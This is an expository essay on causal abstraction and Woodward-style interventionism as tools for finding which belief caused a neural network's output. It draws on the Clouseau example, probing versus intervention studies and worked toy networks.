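# Causal abstraction and interchange interventions as a test of which belief drove an output

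## The question of which belief produced an output

Causal abstraction is a relation between a detailed causal description of a system and a much simpler one that still correctly predicts what happens when someone interferes with the system. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) turned this relation into a method for studying neural networks, the family of programs that includes language models. A researcher writes down a small causal model of how a network might arrive at its answers, pairs each variable in the model with part of the network, and then alters those parts to see whether the answers change as the model predicts. The method bears on an older problem in the philosophy of mind. A person, or perhaps a network, may hold two beliefs that would each explain what they said, yet have acted on only one of them.

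Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, illustrate the problem with Inspector Clouseau. A butler has told Clouseau that he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the morning train is out of service. Either belief, with some ordinary background knowledge, is enough to show that the butler is lying, and Clouseau concludes that he is. People ordinarily assume that he may have relied on the belief about the hotel, the one about the train, or both, and that there is normally a fact about which it was. He may have believed for months that the hotel was closed and still not have used that belief this time.

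In a companion case about desires, Alice wants to send some e-mail and to talk to her research assistant, and she can do both at her office. She may have gone there only because she wanted to talk to her assistant, even though her desire to send e-mail would have been enough on its own. A desire can therefore be sufficient for an action without having caused it.

### Propositional modularity

Beliefs and desires are propositional attitudes. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, explains these as attitudes, such as believing or wanting, toward propositions, such as that it is hot outside. Ramsey and colleagues hold that the everyday understanding of these states is committed to propositional modularity, the view that beliefs are functionally discrete, are semantically interpretable, and help to cause other beliefs and, in the end, behaviour.

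Functional discreteness means that a person can gain or lose a single belief, and that a belief can have effects on its own. For example, Henry wakes from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. This independence is limited, because nobody could have that belief without knowing a good deal about keys and refrigerators. Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, adds that a person who forgets that he unplugged the phone also stops believing that he unplugged something, so people probably do not gain and lose beliefs one at a time. She accepts functional discreteness with that qualification.

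A state is semantically interpretable if it has content that people use to explain and predict. For example, someone who believes that snow will delay the train and learns that there is snow will typically come to believe that the train will be late.

The Clouseau case requires him to have two states, each identifiable by what it is about, and one must be able to have an effect while the other has none. Many psychological models of memory from before the rise of neural networks easily meet this requirement. In a "semantic network", for example, every remembered proposition has its own node, linked to the concepts involved. A modeller can delete one node without changing the rest, and can tell which nodes became active during a search of memory.

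### How a neural network turns an input into an output

A neural network consists of simple units joined by connections. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* sorts them into input units, output units, and the hidden units between. While the network processes an input, every unit takes a number, its activation. Each connection has a number too, its weight, which fixes how strongly one unit influences the next and whether it raises or lowers the next unit's activation. Units usually stand in layers. In the simplest design, each layer computes its activations from the layer before:

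activation of a unit = f(weight₁ × activation₁ + weight₂ × activation₂ + … + bias)

The activations on the right are those of the sending units. The bias is a constant belonging to the receiving unit, and f is a simple function, such as one that squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1. The activations of one layer, listed in order, form a vector.

Geiger and colleagues describe a small network that adds three whole numbers. It has three hidden units, no biases, and an activation function that leaves each weighted sum unchanged. The weights into the first hidden unit are 1, 1 and 0, so its activation is the sum of the first two inputs. The weights into the second are 1, 1 and 1, and those into the third are 0, 0 and 1. For the input (1, 2, 3), the hidden activations are (3, 6, 3). The output weights are 0, 1 and 0, so the output is 0 × 3 + 1 × 6 + 0 × 3 = 6.

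The weights stay the same for every input, while the activations change. Programmers seldom set the weights by hand. They start with random values, give the network examples with the desired outputs, and use backpropagation to repeatedly adjust every weight slightly to reduce the error. After training, a single unit often has no simple interpretation, such as "the sum of the first two inputs". The network has a distributed representation, in which many units or weights together encode one piece of information and each also helps encode many others.

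A language model applies the same principles on a much larger scale. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025) describes the usual design, the transformer. A transformer converts each word of the input into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of blocks. Each block has an attention layer, which brings in information from elsewhere in the text, and a fully connected layer. The model then outputs a probability for every word that could come next.

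### The argument that a network has no separate beliefs

Ramsey and colleagues based their argument on two very small networks. Network A had 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. It was trained to classify 16 propositions as true or false, among them "Dogs have fur" and "Fish have gills" (true) and "Cats have fins" (false). The input for each proposition was a string of 16 ones and zeros, eight for the animal and eight for the attribute. Training stopped once the output was above 0.9 for every true proposition and below 0.1 for every false one. If each unit connects to every unit in the next layer, as is usual, Network A has only 68 weights, and all 16 propositions share them.

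The argument depends on that sharing. No weight or unit in Network A stands for the proposition that dogs have fur. Whenever the network responds to an input, many weights, biases and hidden units take part, and each carries information relevant to many propositions. Ramsey and colleagues conclude that it makes no sense to ask whether the representation of one proposition played a causal role in the response. They also trained Network B on the same propositions plus "Fish have eggs". In a semantic network, the extra proposition would be one extra node, but the differences between Networks A and B are scattered over the whole system, so nobody can point to the part that is the new belief.

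Network A draws no conclusions from premises, so Clouseau's situation does not strictly arise in it. The closest parallel is generalisation, as when the network correctly classified "Cats have legs" as true although it was not trained on that sentence. On the argument just given, it has no clear meaning to ask whether the network did so because of what it had stored about dogs' legs or about cats' paws.

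Ramsey and colleagues concluded that if human memory works like these networks, then nothing in people matches the everyday notion of a belief, and beliefs no more exist than phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought burning things gave off. They took no position on whether human memory does work like that. Egan replied that a representation can be spread out and still be a cause.

Two of the objections they consider bear on what a test on activations could show. The first is that the belief is the activation pattern itself. When Network A processed "Dogs have fur", its four hidden units took the values 21, 75, 73 and 12, and that vector is a discrete state. They answer that people believe for years that kangaroos are marsupials, while an activation pattern exists only as long as the network is processing the input. A critic might then identify the lasting belief with a disposition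 to produce the pattern. They reply, returning to the Clouseau example, that the same weights underlie all of a network's dispositions, so we cannot say that the disposition concerning the train took part in an inference and the one concerning the hotel did not.

The first of these answers has less force against the question about Clouseau than against a general theory of belief. Philosophers distinguish dispositional beliefs, which a person has even when asleep, from occurrent ones, which are active at a given moment. Chalmers suggests that in a neural network the weights would encode dispositional beliefs and the activations would encode occurrent ones. The question about Clouseau is which belief was active when he judged the butler, so a passing state is the right kind of thing to look for.

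Ramsey and colleagues also conceded that a network might encode propositions in some functionally discrete way that nobody had yet noticed, and that finding such an encoding would seriously undermine their argument. They thought critics had to show that this was likely. Critics can look for such an encoding using causal abstraction, which involves swapping activations between inputs.

### Containing information, using it, and using it this time

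Three easily confused claims about a network need different evidence: that it contains the information that the hotel is closed, that it uses this information, and that on this occasion it used this information rather than the information about the train.

Researchers usually support the claim that a network contains a piece of information by training a probe, a simple classifier that reads the information from the network's activations. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it to produce its output. In the adding network, for example, the first hidden unit always equals the sum of the first two inputs, so a probe would read that sum without error. But the weight from this unit to the output is zero, so changing its activation from 3 to 9 leaves the output at 6.

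Trained networks show the same gap between what a probe can read and what affects the output. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and computes a vector for each, to count black shapes. In the final layers, probes could read the total from the vector of a single shape with over 90% accuracy, yet replacing that vector with the corresponding one from an image with a different total did not change the network's answer. In the middle layers, probes did poorly, but the same replacement could change the answer from one to two, even though the shape was present in both images. The experiment used one network and artificial images, with 20 pairs of images for the replacements. This is enough to show that the two measures can give different results, but it provides little evidence of how often they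 do.

*Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022), a study of the language model BERT, points out that a model can use a property only if that property can be extracted from its representations, although being extractable is not enough. This requirement follows from a theorem of information theory, which states that processing cannot add information that was missing from the input. The middle-layer result is compatible with the requirement because the theorem allows any method of extraction, whereas Huang and Chang's probes were linear. A linear probe can miss information that later layers are able to use.

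To show that a network used a belief, a researcher has to change something inside the network and watch the output. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes causal relevance, which means that changing a component changes the behaviour, from causal role, which is what the component does. Even a clear effect can fit several accounts of the role. If disabling some units stops a network from calling the butler a liar, those units may have carried the belief about the hotel, the belief about the train, a general suspicion of butlers, or the verdict itself.

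Showing that a belief produced the output on a particular occasion requires still more evidence. A network might use information about the hotel in most of its judgments but not in this one, just as Alice's wish to send e-mail might motivate her on most days but not today.

### Why behaviour cannot settle it

Budding gives a simple example of behaviour that fits two explanations. A network correctly sorts pictures of cats and dogs. Its answers fit the rule that pointy ears mean a cat and floppy ears a dog, but they fit equally well the rule that slitted pupils mean a cat and round pupils a dog. The two rules would classify a picture of a dog with floppy ears and slitted pupils differently, so the network's answer would support one over the other. But Budding notes that the better-supported rule would still only describe the network's behaviour, without identifying the internal structure that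 produces it.

The Clouseau case can take an equally simple form. Let H be 1 if the system believes that the hotel is closed and 0 if it does not. Let T be 1 if it believes that the train is cancelled and 0 if it does not. Let L be 1 if it judges the butler a liar and 0 otherwise. H and T are belief variables: their values stand for whether the system believes something. Suppose now that the hotel closes and the railway withdraws the train on the same day each year, and that the system always hears of both. Then only two inputs ever occur, one with H = T = 1 and one with H = T = 0. The system answers L = 1 to the former and L = 0 to the latter. Exactly four rules for getting L from H and T fit those answers:

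| H | T | Does it occur? | L = H | L = T | L = H and T | L = H or T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | yes | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | yes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | no | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | no | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Under L = H, the belief about the train has no effect, and under L = T, the belief about the hotel has no effect. All four rules will produce the same answers no matter how many times the two inputs recur.

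One could test the missing cases, for example by telling the system that the hotel has closed early while the train still runs. That would narrow down the possible rules but might still not show which belief produced the verdict. Suppose the answers fit "H or T". A system could follow that rule by checking the hotel first and considering the train only if the hotel is open. Another could check the train first. The two would agree on every input in the table, but when H = T = 1, different beliefs would produce their verdicts. Asking the system for its reasons doesn't settle the question either, because its explanation is another output and may have a different cause from the verdict.

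Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that methods for mapping internal states onto beliefs and desires are too fragile for interpretation, which should rest on behaviour instead. Fragility is a fair worry about any particular experiment, but behaviour still can't distinguish between explanations that predict the same behaviour. Chalmers recalls an old division among philosophers over what evidence an interpreter may use. Donald Davidson's interpreter has only the subject's behaviour, whereas David Lewis's has all the physical facts about the subject. Only Lewis's interpreter has any evidence that could distinguish the system that checks the hotel first from the one that checks the train first.

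## Woodward's account of causes as difference-makers

Whether Clouseau's belief about the hotel caused his verdict depends partly on what it takes for one thing to cause another. Experiments that alter a network's activations fit most naturally with interventionism, the view that a cause is something one could in principle use to change its effect. The philosopher James Woodward set out this view in the most detail in *Making Things Happen* (2003).

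On Woodward's account, X causes Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y, or the probability of Y, given some setting of the other variables. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* defines the effect as the value Y would have if someone set X to one value, minus the value Y would have if they set X to another, in the same background circumstances.

Suppose that Clouseau follows the rule "H or T", so that either belief is enough for him to judge the butler a liar:

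- with T fixed at 0, changing H from 0 to 1 changes L from 0 to 1, an effect of 1
- with T fixed at 1, changing H from 0 to 1 leaves L at 1, an effect of 0

A variable needs to make a difference at only one setting to be a cause, so H is a cause of L, and by the same reasoning so is T. If he follows the rule L = T instead, H makes no difference at any setting and is not a cause of L. The first hidden unit of the adding network is also not a cause of the network's output.

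These are claims about what causes what in general. They leave open which belief caused the verdict on a particular day when Clouseau held both.

Fixing the other variables can also reveal hidden effects. Suppose Z always equals X, and Y = X − Z. Changing X alone never changes Y, because the effects along the two routes from X to Y cancel out. But if Z is fixed at 0, Y equals X. Woodward calls X a direct cause of Y if changing X changes Y while every other variable under consideration stays fixed, and a contributing cause if X makes a difference to Y along a chain of direct causes.

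### What counts as an intervention

Not every way of changing X is a fair test. A fall in air pressure lowers the reading on a barometer and also brings storms, so a low reading predicts a storm. But pushing the needle down does not bring one. The computer scientist Judea Pearl marks the difference with a "do" operator, where do(reading = low) means that someone has set the reading from outside:

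P(storm | reading = low) > P(storm), but P(storm | do(reading = low)) = P(storm)

Woodward's definition of an intervention, which Baumgartner, in *Interventionist Causal Exclusion and Non-reductive Physicalism*, quotes in full, has four conditions. In a drug trial, let X be whether a patient takes the drug, Y whether the patient recovers, and I the experimenter's decision about who should get it. I is an intervention on X with respect to Y only if it meets all of these:

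1. *I causes X.* The trial fails here if patients throw their pills away, so that the experimenter's decision has no effect on who takes the drug.
2. *I acts as a switch, so that X no longer depends on its other causes.* An experimenter who gives people extra money changes their incomes without meeting this condition, because their incomes still depend on their jobs as well.
3. *I affects Y only through X.* The trial fails here if patients learn that they are in the treatment group and the hope this gives them helps them recover. This is the placebo effect.
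4. *I is statistically independent of any other cause of Y that acts by a route that does not go through X.* The trial fails here if the patients who receive the drug were healthier to begin with.

The last two conditions still allow the experimenter's decision to be correlated with some other causes of recovery. If the drug works by killing a bacterium, the decision will be correlated with the bacterium's death, which itself causes recovery. Woodward (2000), in *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences*, explains that this is harmless because the bacterium's death lies on the path from the drug to recovery. He also describes a proper intervention on the barometer, in which the experimenter lets a random number generator choose a high or low reading, moves the dial to that reading and nails it in place. The reading then no longer depends on the air pressure, and its correlation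 with storms disappears.

The intervention need not be one that anybody can carry out. The moon's gravity causes the tides, although perhaps no physical process could change the moon's pull without also disturbing the tides in some other way. Woodward thinks it is enough that we can use Newtonian theory to calculate what would happen if the pull alone changed. This question seldom arises for single activations in an artificial network, because a researcher can overwrite their values directly.

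The definition uses causal words to explain causation, so it cannot reduce causation to something else. But its circularity doesn't make it useless, because one can check that the experimenter's decision was an intervention without already knowing whether the drug works. The check does require knowing some causal facts about the decision and about other influences on recovery.

### Explanation and invariance

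Woodward holds that an explanation should answer what he calls "what-if-things-had-been-different" questions. In a well-known example from the philosopher Wesley Salmon, a man takes birth control pills and does not become pregnant. People who take the pills regularly seldom become pregnant, but the pills do not explain his case, because he would not have become pregnant without them either. Likewise, an explanation of Clouseau's verdict that cites his belief about the hotel should show what he would have concluded if he had believed that the hotel was open.

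A generalisation can support such answers only if it is invariant, meaning that it describes how one variable changes with another and continues to hold when someone intervenes on the first. The link between barometer readings and storms is not invariant, because it no longer holds when someone fixes the reading with a nail.

Invariance comes in degrees, and a generalisation can be invariant within limits. A spring stretches in proportion to the force on it until the force is large enough to deform it. The proportionality still explains how far the spring stretches under a small weight. Similarly, the rule "H or T" could explain a system's verdicts about butlers even if it failed for questions about train drivers, provided it held under interventions on H and T within its range. A researcher who proposes such a rule for a network therefore needs to specify the inputs for which it should hold.

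### Causes relative to a set of variables

Under Woodward's 2003 definition, X causes Y relative to a set of variables. The set matters because the test of direct causation requires the researcher to fix every other variable in it. If the set contains only H, T and L, H is a direct cause of L. Suppose a researcher adds a variable for whether Clouseau finds the butler's story impossible, and the beliefs affect his verdict only through that variable. H is then an indirect cause of L, because changing H has no effect on L when the new variable is fixed.

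The choice of variables can also rule out a question. If a researcher replaces H and T with one variable, "believes something that contradicts the butler", no result about that variable can show whether the belief about the hotel or the belief about the train mattered.

Woodward later dropped variable relativity from his definition of a contributing cause. *Variable relativity of causation is good* (2022) defends the original version, arguing that interventionism is supposed to supply causal concepts that help people reason about how they could manipulate things. Once a researcher has chosen the variables, the system determines what would happen under interventions on them, so the relativity does not make causal claims a matter of taste. The choice of variables still needs some justification, and Woodward has proposed several criteria for it.

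One criterion is that an intervention on the variable should have a definite effect. Total cholesterol is a standard example of a variable that fails, which *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice* takes from earlier work by Spirtes and Scheines. In the example, total cholesterol is the sum of LDL, which promotes heart disease, and HDL, which protects against it. Two diets could raise the total by the same amount, one by adding LDL and the other by adding HDL, and have opposite effects on heart disease. Raising total cholesterol therefore has no definite effect on heart disease, while raising LDL does.

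It must also make sense for the same thing to change from one value of the variable to another. Woodward doubts that a variable with the values "trout", "kitten" and "raven" qualifies, because nobody has a coherent idea of what it would be to turn a raven into a trout. It should also be possible to set each variable in the set independently of the others. Total cholesterol, LDL and HDL together fail this criterion, since fixing any two fixes the third.

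Other criteria concern the causal relationships that the variables let us describe. Woodward explains three of these criteria in the summaries of his papers under *Articles*. A relationship is stable if it continues to hold when background conditions change. It is specific to the extent that it approaches the ideal of one cause with one effect. It is proportional if changes in the cause correspond to changes in the effect and the description of the cause contains no irrelevant detail.

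### Yablo's pigeon

The philosopher Stephen Yablo introduced proportionality with the example of a pigeon. Its trainers have taught it to peck at red things and nothing else. They show it a scarlet triangle and it pecks. Was the cause that the triangle was scarlet, or that it was red? The answer becomes clearer when one considers what the pigeon would have done with other triangles:

| Triangle | Scarlet? | Red? | Coloured? | Does the pigeon peck? |
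|---|---|---|---|---|
| scarlet | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| crimson | no | yes | yes | yes |
| blue | no | no | yes | no |

Only the "Red?" column matches the pecking. "Scarlet" is too narrow, because it wrongly suggests that the pigeon would have ignored a crimson triangle, and "coloured" is too broad. Being scarlet still counts as a cause on Woodward's definition, because changing the triangle from scarlet to blue would stop the pecking. Proportionality is therefore a reason to prefer one true causal claim to another.

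The same reasoning supports naming a belief, rather than its exact physical realisation, as the cause of an action. Baumgartner gives the example of Shamus, who believes that speculative assets promise high profits and reaches for the telephone to call his investment banker. An exact pattern of firing neurons realised that belief, much as scarlet is a specific shade of red. If one neuron had fired a millisecond later, Shamus would presumably have had the same belief and made the same call.

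In a network, the exact pattern is a vector of activations. If one hidden unit of Network A had taken a very slightly different value when the network processed "Dogs have fur", the network would almost certainly still have classified the proposition as true. An explanation that cites the exact vector therefore includes detail that made no difference.

This argument holds only if the different realisations of a belief do in fact have the same effect. If Shamus called his banker only when a certain neuron fired early, the timing would belong in the explanation. Woodward accordingly says in lecture slides that the right level of description is always an empirical matter, and it is sometimes fine-grained.

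In *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, Franklin-Hall (2016) argues that interventionism cannot justify the preference for high-level explanations. She contends that without effective limits on which variables are allowed, interventionism either fails to favour such explanations or favours ones that are too abstract. Suppose that the pigeon also pecks whenever a bell rings. The variable "red triangle or bell" matches its pecking better than "red triangle" does, although it is a worse description of what happened when the trainers showed it the triangle. For a network, a researcher could define a variable that equals 1 for exactly those activation vectors that lead to the answer "liar". This variable would match the verdict perfectly without identifying any belief about hotels or trains. Proportionality can help a researcher choose between a belief and its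 exact realisation, but only if there is an independent reason to think that the variable stands for a belief.

### The objection that nobody can intervene on a belief

Baumgartner argues that, on Woodward's 2003 definition, beliefs as non-reductive physicalists understand them do not cause bodily movements. Non-reductive physicalists hold that a belief supervenes on a physical state without being identical to it, which means the belief cannot change unless the physical state changes too. The physical state may change slightly while the belief stays the same.

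Let M be Shamus's belief, P the brain state that realises it, and P\* the contraction of his arm muscles. The argument runs as follows:

1. M causes P\* only if there could be an intervention on M with respect to P\*.
2. P causes P\*, and it does so by a route that does not go through M, because supervenience is not a causal relation and so M does not cause P.
3. An intervention on M would therefore have to be statistically independent of P.
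4. But anything that changes M necessarily changes P as well.
5. So there can be no intervention on M with respect to P\*, and M does not cause P\*.

The definition also requires other causes of P\* to stay fixed while M changes, but P has to change whenever M does. Suppose someone tells Shamus that a credit crunch has made speculative assets unprofitable, and his arm relaxes. We would naturally say that the news changed his mind and thereby changed what he did. But it also changed his brain state, so under the 2003 definition it was not an intervention on his belief.

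An older version of the objection, by the philosopher Jaegwon Kim, assumes that every physical effect has a sufficient physical cause and that physical effects do not routinely have a second, mental cause. Baumgartner needs neither assumption, because his argument requires only that the brain state makes some difference to the movement.

One could avoid this problem by denying that the belief (M) and the brain state (P) are distinct. If M is P, an intervention on one is an intervention on the other. But a belief that many different patterns could realise is not identical to any one of them, and that was the reason for preferring the belief as the cause.

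### Woodward's revised definition

In a 2008 paper Woodward suggested that a causal claim is ill-defined if the interventions that would give it a meaning are impossible. Baumgartner replied that this does not help, because "The belief caused the movement" would then be either meaningless or impossible for interventionism to assess, instead of false.

Woodward (2011), in *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion*, took a different line, arguing that exclusion arguments are mistaken about what one should hold fixed. In substance, his revised definition is this:

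*X causes Y, relative to a set of variables, if some intervention on X would change Y while the other variables stay fixed, except for those on a path from X to Y and those related to X by supervenience. An intervention on X may also change whatever realises X, and this does not count as a separate route to Y.*

Woodward (2022), in *Modeling Interventions in Multi-level Causal Systems*, adds that the change in the realiser must be consistent with the change in the high-level variable X. He denies that the realiser is a confounder, meaning a separate influence that could make X falsely appear to be a cause.

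The exception is justified because nobody can be in a brain state that realises a belief and lack the belief. By contrast, a healthy patient could go without a drug and still recover, which is why experimenters make sure that the treatment group is no healthier than the control group. The original requirement would also exclude too many causes. Heating a sealed container of gas raises the pressure, and physicists do not require this to happen while every molecule keeps its original motion. If the requirement were right, temperature would have no effects, and neither would anything else that supervenes on smaller things without being identical to them.

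So the revised definition blocks Baumgartner's argument, but it is harder to say whether it gives any positive reason to think that beliefs are causes. Baumgartner examines the revised versions of interventionism with this question in mind in *Rendering Interventionism and Non-Reductive Physicalism Compatible*. Suppose one person thinks that Shamus's brain state alone causes his arm to relax and that his belief merely accompanies it, while another thinks that the belief is a cause. Both expect his arm to relax when he hears about the credit crunch. Every intervention on the belief also changes the brain state, so no experiment of this kind can decide between them.

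Woodward's 2003 book suggests an answer in its slogan "No causal difference without a difference in manipulability relations". On this view, two people who agree about the result of every possible intervention have no causal disagreement left. This view is consistent, but it will not persuade anyone who, like Kim, thinks that causing something takes more than making a difference to it. Kim objected that there is only one causal process, the physical one. An interventionist can accept that and still hold that "the belief changed" and "the brain state changed" both accurately describe what made the difference, and that the belief description leaves out irrelevant detail.

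A related dispute concerns causal Bayesian networks, a framework that combines causal diagrams with probabilities. Gebharter argued that this framework supports the exclusion argument. Stern and Eva, in *Anti-reductionist Interventionism*, reply that his version of the argument relies on unmotivated assumptions. They use the same framework to develop a theory of causal inference for systems with several levels.

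The revised definition therefore explains how a high-level variable can make a difference. It does not show that a belief has any influence beyond that of the physical state that realises it, but a test of which belief a system used does not require this. Someone who asks whether Clouseau relied on his belief about the hotel or his belief about the train is comparing two beliefs, each with its own physical basis, not a belief with the state that realises it.

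### Belief variables and the activations that realise them

Under the revised definition, a researcher can intervene on H in a network by changing the activations that realise H, but this allowance does not cover the activations that realise T. If changing H also changes T, and T affects the verdict, then T confounds the experiment, as in the trial with the healthier patients. The researcher therefore has to specify which aspects of the activations realise each belief.

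This is where the sharing of units that Ramsey and colleagues emphasised becomes a practical difficulty, though not always an insuperable one. Imagine a network in which two units carry both beliefs. The activation of one is H + T, and the activation of the other is H − T:

| H | T | First unit (H + T) | Second unit (H − T) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
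| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Neither unit stands for either belief. When the network holds both beliefs, its activations are (2, 0). Overwriting the first unit with 0 gives (0, 0), which removes both beliefs, so a change in the verdict would not show which of them mattered. But changing the activations to (1, −1) removes the belief about the hotel and leaves the one about the train. We can therefore intervene on each belief separately, even though the two share all their units. In a network where no change to the activations could remove one belief without the other, H and T would fail Woodward's criterion of independent manipulation, and it would be doubtful that they were functionally discrete.

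The cholesterol example illustrates another way such an experiment can go wrong. In a large network, many activation vectors may count as realising H = 1. If only some of them lead to the answer "liar", "setting H to 1" is as ambiguous as "raising total cholesterol", and the result will depend on which vector the researcher inserts. Researchers can check for this by making the same change to H with vectors taken from many different inputs. Consistent results support treating H as a single variable. If the results vary, H probably combines states that affect the output differently, and the researcher needs a finer description.

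## When a simple causal model describes a neural network

In *Abstracting Causal Models*, Beckers and Halpern (2018) ask when a causal model of beliefs, desires and intentions is a faithful abstraction of a causal model of neurons. They answer, building on earlier work in machine learning, that the two models must give the same results under interventions. Stating this precisely requires writing the neurons and the beliefs in the same mathematical form.

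### A network as a causal model

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) defines a causal model as a pair (V, F). V is a set of variables, each with a set of possible values. F contains one mechanism for each variable, a function that computes the variable's value from the values of its direct causes. A variable with no causes in the model has a constant as its mechanism. If no variable is among its own causes, the mechanisms determine exactly one value for each variable, and we can find these values by starting with the variables that have no causes and working forward. Run(M) is the resulting list of values for a model M.

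An intervention replaces a variable's mechanism with a constant, like nailing a barometer's dial in place. The variable's effects respond to the new value, but its former causes don't change. Researchers also give a model its input by intervening to fix the input variables.

A feedforward network, in which activations pass only from earlier layers to later ones, already has this form. Each unit is a variable, and its mechanism is the formula for its activation, including the weights and the bias. The adding network, for example, is a causal model with seven variables. Three are the inputs x₁, x₂ and x₃, and the other four have these mechanisms:

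h₁ = x₁ + x₂
h₂ = x₁ + x₂ + x₃
h₃ = x₃
y = h₂

If someone fixes h₂ at 10, y becomes 10 whatever the inputs are, while h₁ and h₃ stay as they were.

Only the high-level model is a hypothesis, because researchers can read every weight in this low-level model. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) point out in *Causal Abstraction* that in this sense we already know all the low-level causal facts about a network, but that these facts do not help people understand it.

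### Exact transformation

Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, proposed a condition under which two causal models describe the same system at different levels of detail. They called the relation an exact transformation. Without probabilities, which the original version included, the condition is:

τ(Run(ℒ_i)) = Run(ℋ_ω(i)), for every intervention i that ω covers

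The symbols have these meanings:

- ℒ is the low-level model, here the network, and ℋ is the high-level model.
- i is an intervention on the network, such as overwriting the activations that realise the belief that the hotel is closed. ℒ_i is the network after this intervention.
- Run(ℒ_i) is the list of all the activations that result.
- τ translates that list into values of the high-level variables, such as "no belief about the hotel, a belief about the train, and the verdict that the butler is lying".
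- ω translates the intervention, for example from "overwrite these activations" to "set the hotel belief to 0".
- Run(ℋ_ω(i)) is the list of values in the high-level model after the translated intervention.

Beckers and Halpern describe the condition using two ways to compute high-level values. One can intervene on the network, run it and translate the result, or translate the intervention and run the simple model. The condition holds if both give the same values for every intervention that ω covers.

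Rubenstein and colleagues also place two requirements on ω. First, every high-level intervention must correspond to at least one low-level intervention, so that anything one can do in the simple model could also be done to the system. Second, ω must preserve the way interventions build on each other. For example, removing one light bulb from a room is part of removing that bulb and another, and the high-level versions of these interventions must be related in the same way.

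Total cholesterol fails the test because raising LDL and raising HDL by the same amount have opposite effects but translate to the same high-level intervention. The high-level model predicts the same effect for both, so it must be wrong about at least one.

Beckers and Halpern object that exact transformation is too permissive. A researcher chooses τ and ω separately, so a convenient choice of ω can hide an important difference between the models. In the probabilistic version, a convenient choice of probabilities can also hide one. They therefore define a series of stricter relations in which τ determines ω, and they expect one of these, constructive abstraction, to be the most useful in practice.

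### Constructive abstraction

To build a constructive abstraction, a researcher sorts the low-level variables into non-overlapping groups, one for each high-level variable and, if needed, one for variables the high-level model ignores. For each high-level variable, the researcher then defines a map, π, from the activations of its group to the variable's values. Together these maps determine both τ and ω. The high-level model is a constructive abstraction of the network if τ and ω satisfy the equation above.

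Only interventions that set whole groups of variables count. Beckers and Halpern illustrate why with an election in which 99 people vote on a proposition. The high-level model divides the voters into three groups of 33 and records only how many votes each group casts in favour. Making voter 3 vote in favour has no counterpart in this model, because it does not fix the group's total. Likewise, if a group of units carries a belief, overwriting one unit may not set the belief to any particular value.

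*Causal Abstraction* divides the construction into three steps, which are ignoring some variables, merging others into groups, and merging values that make no relevant difference. Merging "scarlet" and "crimson" into "red" in the pigeon example is the third step.

In *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, Lorenz and Tull (2026) observe that researchers have no unified formalism for causal abstraction and do not agree on which version suits which situation. They propose a stricter version that requires the two models to match in their individual mechanisms as well as in the results of interventions.

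### A network that compares two pairs

Geiger, Harding and Icard illustrate constructive abstraction with a small network they designed by hand. It receives four inputs, each 0 or 1, grouped into a left pair (x₁ and x₂) and a right pair (x₃ and x₄). The correct answer is 1 if both pairs contain equal values or if neither does, and 0 if only one does. Psychologists use a version of this task with pictures to test abstract reasoning in infants and nonhuman animals.

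A simple algorithm for the task has two intermediate variables:

- B₁ = 1 if x₁ = x₂, and 0 otherwise
- B₂ = 1 if x₃ = x₄, and 0 otherwise
- C = 1 if B₁ = B₂, and 0 otherwise

An XNOR gate checks whether two binary values are equal, so this is a circuit of three XNOR gates. B₁ is like a very simple belief variable, since its value represents whether the system registers the left pair as matching.

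The network has 13 units: four inputs, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. It has no biases, and its activation function is ReLU(n) = max(0, n), which replaces negative numbers with 0. In the matrices below, each row contains the weights from one unit to the units of the next layer:

```
W₁ =   1  −1   0   0      W₂ =   1  −1   1   0      W₃ =   1
      −1   1   0   0             1  −1   1   0             1
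       0   0   1  −1            −1   1   0   1            −0.99
       0   0  −1   1            −1   1   0   1            −0.99
```

The first hidden layer computes the differences within each pair:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)
h₃ = ReLU(x₃ − x₄), h₄ = ReLU(x₄ − x₃)

If the left pair matches, h₁ and h₂ are both 0. If it does not, one of them is 1. Their sum, a = h₁ + h₂, therefore equals |x₁ − x₂|, which is 1 when the left pair differs and 0 when it matches. In the same way, b = h₃ + h₄ = |x₃ − x₄|. The second hidden layer depends only on a and b:

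g₁ = ReLU(a − b), g₂ = ReLU(b − a), g₃ = a, g₄ = b

Since g₁ + g₂ = |a − b|, the output is:

y = ReLU(|a − b| − 0.99(a + b))

| Left pair | Right pair | a | b | Calculation | y | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| matches | matches | 0 | 0 | ReLU(0 − 0) | 0 | 1 |
| differs | matches | 1 | 0 | ReLU(1 − 0.99) | 0.01 | 0 |
| matches | differs | 0 | 1 | ReLU(1 − 0.99) | 0.01 | 0 |
| differs | differs | 1 | 1 | ReLU(0 − 1.98) | 0 | 1 |

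The 2025 paper prints the last two weights as +0.99, but with those values the network gives the wrong answer when both pairs differ. The corresponding formula in *Causal Abstraction* has minus signs on these weights.

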